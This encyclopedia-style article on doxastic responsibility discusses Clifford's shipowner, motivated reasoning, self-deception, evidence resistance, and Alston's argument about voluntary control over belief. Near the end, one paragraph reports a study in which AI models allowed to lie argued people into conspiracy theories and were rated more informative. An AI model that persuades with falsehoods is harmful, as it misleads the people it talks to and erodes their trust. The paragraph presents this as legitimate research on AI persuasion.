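# Blameworthiness for Irrational Belief: Responsibility for Motivated and Evidence-Resistant Beliefs

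## Irrational belief, resistance to evidence and blame

People criticise one another for what they believe, not only for what they do. A mother who refuses to accept that her son bullies other children, or a voter who still insists after two recounts that the count was rigged, is criticised for the belief itself as well as its consequences. Philosophers discuss such criticism under the name of doxastic responsibility, or responsibility for one's beliefs. The subject lies on the border between ethics and epistemology, the theory of knowledge and justified belief. Its main difficulty is that blame appears to require some control, and nobody seems able to believe something just by deciding to, in the way one can decide to stand up. Beliefs that come from wishful thinking, self-deception, partisanship or delusion make the difficulty worse, because the person's thinking has clearly gone wrong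 but it is much less clear that the error was the person's own doing.

Much of the modern discussion goes back to *The Ethics of Belief*, an essay that the English mathematician W. K. Clifford presented to the Metaphysical Society in 1876 and published in the *Contemporary Review* a year later. The essay was controversial. Bivona, in *On W. K. Clifford and ‘The Ethics of Belief,’ 11 April 1876*, counts Matthew Arnold among its sharp critics and William James's "The Will to Believe", twenty years later, among the replies.

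### Clifford's shipowner

The essay opens with a man who is about to send an emigrant ship to sea. He knows that the ship is old, was not very well built, and has often needed repairs. He has heard doubts about its seaworthiness, and they make him unhappy. He thinks that perhaps he ought to have it overhauled and refitted, which would be very expensive. Up to this point he has done nothing wrong, since he has the evidence and sees what it supports.

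He then talks himself out of his doubts. He tells himself that the ship has come through many voyages and storms, so he has no reason to expect trouble on this one. He trusts Providence to look after families leaving home for a better life. He dismisses his suspicions about the honesty of builders and contractors as ungenerous. By the day of sailing he sincerely believes that the ship is safe. He watches it leave without worry, and when it sinks in mid-ocean he collects the insurance.

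Of the owner's considerations, only the record of past voyages is evidence about the ship, and it is poor evidence because those voyages also wore her out. He never has her inspected, the one step that could have settled the matter. In *Taking Care*, DeWeese-Boyd (2007) finds both an omission, since the owner fails to gather the evidence he needs, and an activity, since he makes some effort to collect comforting thoughts. DeWeese-Boyd also takes the owner's early doubts to indicate that he was able to recognise a reason for care, because for a while he did.

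Clifford finds the shipowner guilty of the passengers' deaths. The owner's sincerity is no defence, because he "had no right to believe" what he did on the evidence he had. Clifford then supposes that the ship was sound and made this voyage and many others safely. In his view, the owner would be just as guilty, though nobody would have found him out.

One objection is that the owner is to blame for sending the ship out, not for believing she was safe. He could have been certain of his ship and still had her examined, because so many lives were at stake. Clifford agrees that even a man who cannot help what he believes can choose what to do, but he does not think this excuses the belief. He argues that someone who already holds a view, or wants to hold it, cannot investigate the question as fairly as someone in real doubt, so the belief would bias the inspection that was supposed to make up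 for it. This reply is probably weaker than Clifford needs. It shows that a badly formed belief is dangerous, but an owner could avoid the danger without changing his mind by hiring an independent surveyor.

### Four judgements about one belief

Clifford judges that the owner's belief is false and irrational, and that the owner is responsible and blameworthy for it. He can assert all four judgements in the original story, which makes it easy to infer one from another. Small changes to the story would make some of them true and others false.

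Give the owner an honest surveyor who goes over the ship from end to end and passes her, and let her sink through a flaw in the timber that no inspection could have found. Now his belief is false and perfectly rational. (Clifford's safe voyage is the reverse, a true belief that is irrational all the same.)

In the next case, the owner has a high fever. The surveyor has condemned the ship and the owner has the report, but in his delirium he is sure that she is the soundest ship afloat. His belief is irrational because it contradicts his evidence, but it would make no sense to ask him to defend it, and he is not responsible for it.

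Finally, take a clerk in the owner's office who has been awake for three nights with a sick child. He reads a letter that plainly puts the sailing on Thursday and comes away believing that it is on Tuesday. The clerk can read, and can correct himself, and it makes sense to ask him why he thinks so. He is responsible for a belief that his evidence does not support. Yet few people would blame him, because he has an excuse. (With the passengers' lives at stake they might be less generous, and say that he should have left the letter until he had slept.)

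A person can be responsible for a belief without being at fault for it. People are also responsible for their well-founded beliefs, and can take credit for them. Being responsible also differs from being held responsible by others. Buckley (2025), in *On the Relevance of Self-Disclosure for Epistemic Responsibility*, separates the two and notes that it is natural to think a person must be responsible before others can appropriately hold them responsible. If nobody ever learned what the shipowner had been thinking, nobody would blame him for it, but he would be just as responsible.

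### Two ways of being irrational

The shipowner's belief is irrational because it does not fit his evidence. In *Irrationality*, Sullivan-Bissett (2025) says that a rational belief fits the evidence by being a response to sufficient evidence and by being sensitive to evidence against it.

A person's attitudes can also fail to fit each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of Ali, who believes that he is Superman, that Superman can fly, and that he himself cannot. We can see that something is wrong without knowing anything about Ali's evidence. Similarly, if Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate and that income taxes are legitimate, a left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief has good reasons behind it, but agree that he cannot sensibly keep both. Philosophers call this kind of incoherence structural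 irrationality, and they call a failure to respond to one's reasons, including one's evidence, substantive irrationality.

A belief can fail to fit the evidence without any incoherence. The same encyclopedia entry describes a baseball fan who believes that the Orioles will win today because she overrates the strength of her evidence. Since she does not notice the mistake, the belief does not conflict with anything else in her mind. The shipowner ends up in much the same condition. His attitudes would have conflicted if he had gone on thinking that the ship probably needed a refit while also believing her thoroughly safe. His reflections remove that conflict, leaving his beliefs coherent but a worse fit with the evidence. A person who has a motive to believe something often also has a motive to get rid of whatever conflicts with it, and such a person would pass a test for coherence alone.

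Not everyone accepts the division. Some philosophers use "rationality" only for coherence, and others argue that fitting one's evidence is itself a kind of coherence. But most epistemologists regard failing to respond to one's evidence as irrational, and by that standard the shipowner is irrational however coherent his beliefs are.

Whether a belief counts as irrational can depend on how high the standard is set. Sullivan-Bissett explains that someone who measures people against a perfect reasoner can call a belief understandable, even forgivable, but still irrational, while someone who builds human limits into the standard may withdraw the charge of irrationality. At least when discussing blame, it seems better to let a belief be both forgivable and irrational, because if every hard circumstance made the belief rational, nobody would ever need an excuse for holding it.

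### Motivated belief and evidence-resistant belief

A belief is motivated if it results from the person's wants, fears or values biasing how they gather or weigh evidence. An evidence-resistant belief persists, or hardly weakens, when its holder meets strong evidence against it. Beliefs are often both. Sullivan-Bissett's character Katie believes that her wife is faithful on the basis of an occasional loving word, even though her wife comes home late, takes phone calls in the middle of the night and has lost interest in their intimate life.

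But someone may abandon a motivated belief as soon as they get clear evidence against it. An applicant who badly wants a job may let that hope bias their reading of a polite, non-committal email, and take it as a sign that an offer is on its way. When a rejection arrives the next morning, they immediately give up that belief.

A belief may also resist evidence without being motivated. Sullivan-Bissett describes Glen, who believes that an imposter has replaced his daughter because of a very strange experience he has when he looks at her. He keeps believing this even though the supposed imposter knows things only his daughter could know and nobody else suspects her. The explanation need not involve anything Glen wants, and it is hard to imagine a father wanting this to be true.

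The shipowner's belief is certainly motivated, but it is harder to tell whether it resists evidence, because nobody tests it after it forms. Clifford allows that the man may have ended up unable to think otherwise, but a surveyor who showed him rotten timber might have quickly revived his doubts. In January 1877, a correspondent in The Spectator's *Professor Clifford on Credulity* asked whether the owner was culpably credulous about the ship's soundness or culpably incredulous about her unsoundness, and saw no difference. There may be little difference at any single moment, but there is one over time, because a person can believe on thin evidence and give way at the first objection, or believe on decent evidence and then refuse every correction.

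Motive and resistance bear on blame in different ways. A motive directs attention to the belief's history, to what the person did or neglected while forming it. Resistance raises a question about what the person is able to do now. It can look like obstinacy, which counts against the believer, or like an inability to take the evidence in, which may count in the believer's favour. (The philosopher Mona Simion treats resistance as a malfunction of the capacities that take up evidence.)

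### Three senses of "responsible"

The claim that the shipowner is responsible for his belief is ambiguous. In 1996 the philosopher Gary Watson distinguished two senses of responsibility, attributability and accountability, and Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) added a third, answerability.

A belief is attributable to a person when it is properly their own and expresses something of who they are. In Watson's example, which concerns an action, a friend gives up her ideals for a dull, secure job. One may think her cowardly without thinking that she owes anyone an apology. Luvisotto (2023), in *Two Faces of Responsibility for Beliefs*, argues that people appraise beliefs in this way too, and that philosophers have neglected this kind of appraisal. To appraise someone in this way is to feel something like esteem, admiration or contempt, without demanding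 that the person live by other values. In this sense the shipowner's belief is his because it shows how little he cares about the emigrants compared with the cost of a refit.

A person is answerable for a belief when it makes sense to ask for their reasons for it, and to criticise them if those reasons are poor. Osborne, in *A Social Solution to the Puzzle of Doxastic Responsibility*, adds that the reasons must be the believer's own and must bear on whether the belief is true. If someone asks a shipowner why he thinks his ship is safe, "because a refit costs too much" doesn't answer the question, though it may well explain his belief. Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker, illustrates the limit of answerability with the question "Why are you so short?", which can only be a request for an explanation, because a person's height is not something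 they can justify.

Accountability involves the demands other people make of someone, and the resentment, indignation or sanctions that are fitting when that person fails to meet them. The emigrants' families could resent the owner, since they were entitled to expect more care from him. Many philosophers set stricter conditions for this kind of responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* explains that they do so because penalties and demands raise questions of fairness. Watson thought that one should perhaps moderate such blame for a person whose squalid circumstances made it overwhelmingly hard to develop respect for the standard in question, even though the conduct could still be the person's own.

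Smith denies that attributability, answerability and accountability are different kinds of responsibility; on her view there is only answerability. Part of her argument concerns people with conflicting attitudes, such as someone who fears spiders but sincerely says that they are not dangerous. Shoemaker holds that the irrationality is attributable to this person, who nevertheless cannot answer for it, because nobody has reasons for holding two attitudes that conflict. Smith replies that the person is answerable for both the fear and the belief, and that the irrationality is not a further thing to be responsible for. She also thinks that attributability alone would make people responsible for too much. Obsessive-compulsive disorder deeply affects what a person feels and does, yet no one who knows about it calls the sufferer a coward for being unable to leave the house. Smith thinks that the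 difference between responding with mild disappointment and responding with fury reflects how serious the fault is, and does not show that accountability is a separate kind of responsibility.

Osborne takes a middle position and makes accountability depend on answerability, so that it makes sense to hold people to a norm only if it makes sense to ask them for their reasons. One can use all three terms without settling the dispute, but it affects the hard cases. Suppose it makes no sense to ask Glen to justify his belief about his daughter. If Smith is right, he is then not responsible for it in any sense, whereas on Shoemaker's view the belief may still express something about him.

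### Justifications and excuses

A person who is responsible for something that looks like a fault can offer a justification or an excuse. In *The Power of Excuses*, Sliwa illustrates the difference with two cases of duress. In the first, a villain puts a gun to someone's head and threatens to kill her child unless she compliments his hideous sweater. She lies, but she has done nothing wrong, so she has a justification and needs no excuse. In the second, the police intimidate a witness into false testimony, and a court convicts an innocent person. The threats were serious, but less serious than the years the innocent person will spend in prison. The witness therefore acted wrongly, though the pressure may still excuse her.

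So a justification removes the fault, while an excuse leaves it in place and changes how others may respond to it. Tiredness and stress can work as excuses. On Sliwa's account, they modify a person's responsibility for the wrong without cancelling it, and some response remains appropriate, perhaps one with more compassion and less anger. The account covers only moral wrongs, and Sliwa leaves excuses for false beliefs to later work. The general distinction is also unsettled. Baron observes in *Excuses, Excuses* that justifications and excuses both exculpate, in different ways, and that it has been hard to agree on the difference.

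In the case of belief, the surveyor's clean report gives the owner a justification, because it makes his belief rational. The clerk's three nights without sleep give him an excuse, because they don't make his belief about Tuesday rational. The owner with the fever is exempt rather than justified or excused, because his condition means he temporarily cannot be held responsible for what he thinks.

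Philosophers disagree about where excuses for belief begin. In *Epistemic Blame and the New Evil Demon Problem*, Ballarini discusses two people, Ruth and Dupe, whose experiences, memories and reasoning are indistinguishable from the inside. Ruth lives in the ordinary world, while an all-powerful demon deceives Dupe about nearly everything. Some philosophers hold that justification requires knowledge or a reliable way of forming beliefs, so they conclude that Dupe's beliefs are unjustified and that she merely has an excellent excuse. To many others, Dupe seems as justified as Ruth. Ballarini doubts that the moral distinction between justification and excuse can support the first view, because the ways of drawing it in morality do not carry over neatly to belief. If irrationality means a poor fit with one's own evidence, Dupe has no irrationality to excuse, because she has handled her evidence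 as well as Ruth has. Excuses apply to people like the clerk, who mishandle their evidence.

### The puzzle about control

Suppose that the shipowner's belief is irrational and that he has no excuse. There is still an obstacle to blaming him for it. Osborne sets it out as three claims, in a puzzle that philosophers often trace to William Alston:

- People are sometimes right to hold others responsible for their beliefs.
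- Responsibility for something requires voluntary control over it.
- Nobody has voluntary control over beliefs.

Each claim is plausible, but they cannot all be true. The claim about responsibility fits ordinary practice, since people blame the shipowner on moral grounds. Many philosophers also find something to blame in Ballarini's Carl, who thinks that the Earth is flat and explains away all the evidence that it is round, even if his belief does no moral harm. (They call this epistemic blame, which is blame for failing to believe or inquire as one should.) The claim that responsibility requires control comes from cases like height and heartbeat, for which nobody is to blame. The claim that beliefs are not voluntary is easy to test with an example. If someone offered the shipowner any amount of money to believe, on the spot and without looking, that his ship has a glass hull, he could say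 so and act as if it were true, but he could not come to believe it.

A common answer is that people control their beliefs indirectly. In *Responsibility for Rationality*, Schmidt compares beliefs to headaches. No one can end a headache just by deciding to, but a person can take a painkiller, and so can sometimes be responsible for still having the headache. Similarly, the shipowner could have ordered an inspection. Clifford seems to have had something like this in mind when he held the man responsible for having "knowingly and willingly" worked himself into his conviction. But the shipowner fits this answer unusually well, because he had doubts, saw what was at stake, and took identifiable steps to convince himself. Many people with irrational beliefs have never done anything like this.

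Schmidt also reports a deeper objection, that the comparison with headaches treats a belief as something outside the person, like the state of one's apartment or the behaviour of one's dog. People hold beliefs for reasons, and a rational person who notices that a belief is irrational revises it straight away, without having to take steps to bring about the change. When others criticise someone for ignoring the evidence, they seem to be criticising the belief itself rather than a missed chance to manage it. But the only control that is easy to identify is control over the inquiry that preceded the belief.

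## How motives shape belief and how far evidence still changes it

People often come to believe what they would like to be true, and neither they nor anyone else can identify the step at which it happened. Philosophers and psychologists have tried to explain how a desire can lead to belief in this way. Psychologists and political scientists have also measured how far people change their minds when given good evidence against a belief they are attached to.

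### Mele's conditions for self-deception

It is natural to model self-deception on lying to someone else. The liar knows the truth and sets out to make another person believe the opposite. Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, argues that this model makes self-deception look more mysterious than it is. Applied to a single person, it requires somebody to believe and disbelieve the same thing, and to carry out a plan whose intended victim knows all about it. Mele thinks that ordinary cases involve neither, though other philosophers still hold that self-deception is intentional. On Mele's account, someone who acquires a belief is self-deceived in acquiring it if four conditions hold:

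1. The belief is false.
2. A motive biases how the person treats information that bears on the question, or seems to.
3. This biased treatment causes the belief, and does so in a normal way rather than by a fluke.
4. The evidence the person has at the time supports the opposite belief better.

The first condition only reflects the meaning of "deceived". A motive can lead someone to a true belief in the same way, as it does when the shipowner's ship arrives safely. The third condition excludes cases where bias leads to the belief only by accident. If a man's biased reading of a letter distracted him so much that he fell downstairs, and the concussion somehow left him with the belief, he would not have deceived himself.

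Mele also describes four ways in which a wish can bias someone's treatment of the evidence, and one example can involve all of them. Sam has believed for many years, on good evidence, that his wife Sally would never have an affair. Lately she has been coming home late about twice a week and finding excuses to go out alone after dinner. A close friend tells Sam that people have seen her at a theatre and a bar with a certain Mr Jones. Sam goes on believing that she is faithful, and he is wrong. (He is keeping an old belief, not acquiring a new one, so the four conditions need a small adjustment to fit him.)

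In negative misinterpretation, the wish leads someone to discount evidence they would otherwise have recognised as counting against the belief. Sam might ask Sally about the late evenings, or suggest an innocent explanation for her to agree to, and then consider the matter settled. In positive misinterpretation, he takes the evidence against his belief as evidence for it. He reasons that a woman having an affair would hide it, so Sally's meeting Jones in public shows that there is nothing between them.

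Selective focusing affects what Sam thinks about. He dwells on the happy years of his marriage, and his attention shifts whenever the theatre comes up. He may do this on purpose, because he has told himself that such thoughts are a waste of time, or he may drift away from them simply because they are unpleasant. Selective gathering affects what he finds out. He may set out to investigate fairly and still find an obscure sign of Sally's devotion while missing much more obvious signs of the affair.

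It is harder to explain how a wish could make Sam misread evidence or search for it badly than why he prefers pleasant memories. Mele argues that a wish can trigger biases that everyone has and that don't depend on motives. People give too much weight to vivid information and to whatever comes to mind easily. When they test an idea, they look more for cases that confirm it than for cases that would refute it. A man who hopes that his wife is faithful is likely to start by testing the idea that she is, so he will tend to look more for evidence that she is faithful than for evidence that she isn't.

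The consequences of being wrong also affect what people believe. Mele (2012), in *When Are We Self-Deceived?*, draws on a psychological theory that people need one level of confidence to accept a hypothesis and stop testing it, and another to reject it. The two thresholds can differ because they depend on which mistake the person is more anxious to avoid and on how much effort it would take to find out more. If wrongly suspecting Sally would be a disaster for Sam, a little evidence will convince him that she is faithful, but he will need a great deal to believe that she is having an affair. The theory also explains why some motivated beliefs are unwelcome. An insecure and jealous husband may care most about not being fooled, and so come to believe on thin evidence in an affair that he desperately wants not to be happening.

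Mele does not think the fourth condition is necessary. Betty works for a political candidate and hopes that he is not sexist. She combs through his voting record and asks people in her campaign office about him, but misses weighty evidence that he is sexist. The evidence she ends up with may favour him. Mele still regards her as self-deceived, although some philosophers would not. If an irrational belief is one that the person's own evidence does not support, Betty's belief might not be irrational, and the problem would be her search.

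Other critics think the four conditions are too easy to satisfy. A hungry cat that mistakes a noise for the sound of food going into her bowl might meet them, if cats have beliefs, but hardly anyone would call her self-deceived. Mele offers these critics two further conditions. The person must consciously think there is a significant chance that the belief is false, and the belief must come from reflective reasoning that the person wrongly thinks was done well.

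### Different reasoning or more of it

In a 1990 review, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that goals affect which hypotheses people consider, what they search for in memory, and which rules of inference they apply. She also argued that people cannot believe whatever they like, because they need to construct a justification that seems reasonable to them.

Mele describes an experiment that Kunda published in 1987. In it, 75 women and 86 men read an article alleging that caffeine put women at risk of a breast disease associated in its advanced stages with cancer. They then rated on a six-point scale how convinced they were. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were significantly less convinced than women who consumed little. Among the men, whom the article did not threaten, heavy consumers were slightly more convinced than light ones.

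Among the women who read Kunda's article, heavy coffee drinkers were less convinced than light drinkers when it described serious dangers, but no less convinced when it described only modest ones. A motive to avoid frightening conclusions fits both results better than reliance on relevant experience does, since years of drinking coffee without falling ill would have given the heavy drinkers much the same reason to doubt either version.

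The caffeine study does not show what the women did differently as they read. Gibson (2020), in *Self-deception as omission*, describes two experiments that support Kunda's account more directly. Ginossar and Trope gave people a problem in which a witness says that a green cab was involved in a hit-and-run accident. People judging whether the witness is right should consider how common green cabs are, but they usually neglect this. When the researchers asked them to answer as if they were the cab company's lawyer, they used that information much more reliably. The goal led them to apply a different and better rule. In the other experiment, people came to think that a trait such as introversion helps in business, and then searched their memories for evidence that they had it.

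Peter Ditto and David Lopez proposed a simpler account in 1992, in which people mostly take welcome information at face value and examine unwelcome information more closely. In the first of their three experiments, participants judged which of two students was more intelligent, expecting to work with the one they chose. When one student was unlikeable, they needed less information to decide that he was the less intelligent than to decide that he was the more intelligent. The other two experiments used a supposed medical test. Participants with an unfavourable result waited longer before accepting that the test had finished, and more of them tested themselves again. They also thought of more unusual things in their recent lives that could have affected the result, and rated the test as less accurate.

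Repeating a medical test is reasonable, but repeating it only when the result is bad creates a bias, because some of the good results will also be wrong and nobody will catch them. Ditto and Lopez's account leaves somewhat more room for evidence to change beliefs than Kunda's does. If people give unwelcome information extra thought, strong evidence should hold up, whereas if they choose rules for weighing evidence to suit the conclusion, they may be able to explain strong evidence away.

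Ditto and Lopez also objected that, on an account like Kunda's, people would have to know what conclusion a way of reasoning will lead to before they choose it. Gibson replies that the choice could happen automatically, without the person's knowledge, and thinks that both accounts may be right about different cases. Sam could easily both question his friend's story in a way he would never question Sally's and adopt the convenient rule that guilty people avoid theatres.

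### Political arguments and the backfire effect

Charles Taber and Milton Lodge found similar habits in politics. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006) reports two studies in which a total of fewer than 300 students read arguments about gun control and affirmative action. Although Taber and Lodge encouraged them to be even-handed, the students rated arguments for their own side as stronger. They also thought of objections to opposing arguments while accepting friendly ones with little criticism. When they could choose whose arguments to read, they tended to pick sources they agreed with. Some students' attitudes became more extreme, especially among those who had strong opinions and knew a lot about politics.

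If people react to opposing arguments by becoming more extreme, correcting them might do more harm than good. In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who read a correction stating that Iraq had not had weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that it had. This became known as the backfire effect, and for some years it was a popular explanation of why facts seemed to have so little influence.

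The backfire effect has not held up well. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter ran five experiments with more than 10,100 participants. They tested corrections on 52 issues, choosing polarised ones where backfire seemed most likely, and found no correction that reliably made people's beliefs less accurate. People generally moved towards the facts, even when those facts were embarrassing for their own side.

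These results need not conflict with Taber and Lodge's, because Taber and Lodge measured attitudes to policies, while Wood and Porter measured beliefs about facts, and a person can accept a fact without changing an attitude. Nyhan and Reifler later joined Wood and Porter to study fact-checks of Donald Trump's statements during the 2016 campaign. The fact-checks made his supporters' beliefs more accurate but had no measurable effect on what they thought of him, so a study of attitudes alone would have missed the change in belief.

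### Why resistance alone does not prove bias

Suppose someone is 95% sure of a claim, p, which means they put the odds at 19 to 1 in its favour. They then read a report that p is false. How far they should lower their confidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report would be if p were false than if p were true. If they think the source would deny p in 80% of the cases where p is false and in 20% of those where it is true, the ratio is 4. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, they should divide their odds by 4, which leaves 4.75 to 1, or a confidence of about 83%.

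A second person is also 95% sure of p, but distrusts the source and thinks it would deny p in 60% of the cases where p is false and in 50% of those where it is true. The ratio is only 1.2, so the odds fall to just under 16 to 1, and the person ends up about 94% sure. Three independent reports would bring the first person down to about 23%, given how that person rates the source, but the second would need seventeen to drop below 50%. Both have followed the same rule correctly, but to an observer the second person would look like someone who refuses to face the facts.

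Even people who trust a source equally can change their confidence by very different amounts. Someone who began at 50% and gave the report a ratio of 4 would fall by 30 points, to 20%. The person who began at 95% gave it the same ratio and fell by only 12 points.

Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand used this kind of reasoning in 2020 to criticise much of the research on political bias. In a typical experiment, people with opposed political views evaluate the same evidence, and each group judges evidence against its own views more harshly. But the groups also differ in what they already believed, including whom they trust, and those differences alone could explain why they judge the evidence differently. The objection applies to Taber and Lodge's findings about students. It also applies to some extent to the findings about medical tests, since a person who feels perfectly healthy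 has a reason to double-check a result that suggests otherwise.

None of this clears the second person of bias, because a motive may have produced the distrust. If the source has often been wrong, a ratio of 1.2 may be sensible. If the person distrusts it merely because its reports are unwelcome, this is negative misinterpretation of the kind Mele describes. Either way the person ends up 94% sure, so the size of the change cannot tell us which it was. (The philosopher Neil Levy goes further, and argues that many bad beliefs are rational responses to misleading evidence.)

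In *The Fake News Effect* (2024), Michael Thaler reports an experiment he designed to separate motives from prior beliefs. Participants first answer a factual question with a number that they think is equally likely to be above or below the true answer. They then receive a message saying that the true answer is higher or lower than their guess. The message comes at random from one of two sources, one always truthful and the other always wrong. Participants judge how likely it is that the message came from the truthful source.

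Someone who gets the message "higher" learns nothing from it about whether the source is truthful. A truthful source sends "higher" when the answer is higher, and a false source sends it when the answer is lower. The person thought each had a probability of one half, so the message is equally likely from either source. People who reasoned only from their prior beliefs would therefore trust "higher" and "lower" equally. Thaler's participants trusted the message more when it suited their politics, on subjects that included immigration, crime, racial discrimination and climate change.

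This is better evidence of motivated reasoning than a difference between two political groups, because strong opinions about the question cannot explain it. But it assumes that people can identify the midpoint of their own uncertainty, which some probably do badly. People whose motives affect how far they trust a message may also still be able to change their minds when the evidence is strong.

### Arguing with conspiracy believers

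Conspiracy beliefs seem hard to change with evidence. A common explanation of these beliefs is that they satisfy needs, such as a need for control or certainty, that facts do not meet. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected instead that earlier corrections had been too general, because people often believe the same theory for quite different reasons.

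The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that persuaded them. The AI model GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into a single statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Some then had a three-round conversation in which the model argued against the theory and addressed the evidence they had given. Others talked with it about something unrelated. The conversations averaged just over eight minutes.

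In the first experiment, arguing with the model lowered confidence by 16.8 points more than the unrelated conversation did, an effect of 1.15 standard deviations. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points, or 0.79 standard deviations. In the first experiment, 27.4% of those who argued with the model ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of those who had the unrelated conversation. The average effect had not significantly faded when the researchers contacted the first experiment's participants again ten days and two months later. Confidence fell less, by about 6 points, among those who had called the theory extremely important to their view of the world.

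These figures come from the original analysis, which contained errors. In 2026 *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which reports that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that faulty merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data that September. The samples are slightly smaller, at 748 and 1,346 people, and the average reduction is still about 20%. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Nyhan and his students have reproduced the result in two experiments of their own.

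New experiments also support the finding and help explain it. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied another 2,193 people and varied the conversation to find out which parts mattered. The table shows the average fall in confidence on the 100-point scale for the main versions in the first of their two studies.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall |
|---|---|
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
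| Model informs and does not try to persuade | 11.6 |
| Model gives much shorter replies | 13.8 |
| Participants see the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know that the model wants to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Model persuades without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts was clearly weaker than the standard one. The other comparisons could have missed differences smaller than about 6 points, so tone and length may still have small effects. In the second study, the standard conversation lowered confidence by 14.6 points, a single tailored message with no conversation lowered it by 11.8, and a conversation about an unrelated topic lowered it by only 1.4.

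The effect does not seem to depend entirely on people deferring to a machine they take to be neutral. Those who trusted AI more did change their beliefs more, but the effect was still about 11 points among people whose trust was well below average. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that the effect also persists when people think they are talking to a human.

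The method has also worked on beliefs strongly tied to party loyalty. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. A conversation about the person's own claim reduced their confidence in it, compared with an unrelated conversation or a plain statement that the claim was incorrect. Having the model also tailor its arguments to the person's values made no significant difference. If these beliefs had only been ways of expressing party membership, relevant facts should not have worked better than flat contradiction.

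### How far people revise

Most of the conspiracy believers kept their belief. In the second study in *Just the Facts*, average confidence after the standard conversation was still 66 out of 100, and only 23% of those who had started above the midpoint finished below it. In the first study, ratings were much more spread out after the conversation than before it, partly because only people who started at 50 or above could take part. The wider spread also suggests that some people changed their minds a good deal while others hardly moved.

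It is not obvious whose beliefs evidence cannot change. People whose friends and family shared the theory still responded, and in the second study the size of the effect did not depend significantly on how confident people had been or how important they considered the theory. The effect was smaller among those who thought the arguments they had already heard against it were weak. In data from the 2024 experiments, it was larger among people who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking, though even those with fairly low scores shifted by about 12 points. So a strong conviction that matters to a person and to everyone around them is not by itself a sign that the person cannot revise it. However, average effects do not establish what any particular believer can do, and these experiments were not designed to study people with delusions like Glen's.

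Being able to change one's mind in response to an argument is also not quite the same as being able to recognise a good one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had AI models argue either for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. When the models were free to lie, they could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people who had heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative. But arguments against the theories produced more of the very large changes, and later corrections undid the effect of the misleading arguments. The models also became far worse at promoting conspiracies when the researchers told them to use only accurate information. People seem to respond to what looks like evidence, and will often respond again when someone points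 out what was wrong with it.

In all these experiments, someone else supplied the evidence and kept to the subject. Sam would probably become less sure of Sally if a patient friend went through the late evenings and the theatre with him, point by point. He is much less likely to do this alone, because the wish that biases how he interprets evidence also affects whether he looks for it.

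## Whether blame requires control over what one believes

Sam never decided to believe that Sally was faithful, and he could not have stopped believing it just by deciding to. If people are to blame only for what they control, it seems to follow that he is not to blame. William Alston gave the best-known version of this argument in "The Deontological Conception of Epistemic Justification" (1988). In outline it runs:

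1. A person is to blame for something only if they have voluntary control over it.
2. People do not have enough voluntary control over their beliefs.
3. So people are not to blame for their beliefs.

Alston argued against a theory of justification on which a justified belief is one that a person can hold without violating a duty. He objected that nobody can have a duty to do what they cannot do, and that people cannot choose what to believe. *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 2* (2011), a handout for a Harvard course, explains that he still allowed that a person can be to blame for one thing because it resulted from something else they are to blame for. His conclusion therefore applies to blame for believing as such, and a person may still be to blame for a belief because of an earlier act that led to it.

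The argument matters even if we blame people only for their actions. Odoj (2025), in *Doxastic Responsibility and the Challenge of Doxastic Voluntarism*, sets out three plausible claims that conflict: people have no influence over their beliefs, they have a right to act on their beliefs, and they are sometimes to blame for acting on a belief even when they see nothing wrong in what they did. If the shipowner could not help believing his ship was safe, and had a right to act on that belief, it is hard to say what he did wrong in letting it sail. One could reply that he had no right to act on the belief with so many lives at stake. Odoj instead holds that he had some influence over what he believed.

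### Alston's grades of control

Whether people have enough control over their beliefs depends on what counts as control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024) lists four grades of control from Alston's paper. The first is direct control, and most philosophers now class the other three as indirect.

| Grade | Ordinary example | The same grade applied to belief |
|---|---|---|
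| Basic control | Picturing a pink elephant | Believing something just by deciding to |
| Non-basic immediate control | Opening a door | Settling what one believes at once, by doing something else |
| Long-range control | Getting fit for a marathon | Working towards a chosen belief over months |
| Indirect influence | Becoming more patient by spending time with patient people | Changing one's beliefs through habits, reading and company, often without aiming at any particular belief |

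Alston tests whether people have basic control over their beliefs by imagining an offer of $500 million for believing that the United States is still a British colony. He doubts that anyone could earn it. He then argues that people have no basic control over obviously true beliefs either, because such control would require being able to believe something obviously false. The Harvard handout points out a gap in this step. To control whether she believes that it is raining, a woman standing in the rain would have to be able to stop believing it, but she would not have to be able to believe that it is not raining.

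Some philosophers think people can often stop themselves in this way. In an example of Brian Weatherson's, Mark sees a carton of orange juice in the fridge and believes there is juice in the house, but a housemate has put the carton back empty. Mark is annoyed with himself because his student housemates do this all the time, so he should have considered it before making up his mind. Weatherson counts Mark's belief as voluntary. Others would say that Mark controlled only whether to stop and think, which is indirect control over his belief.

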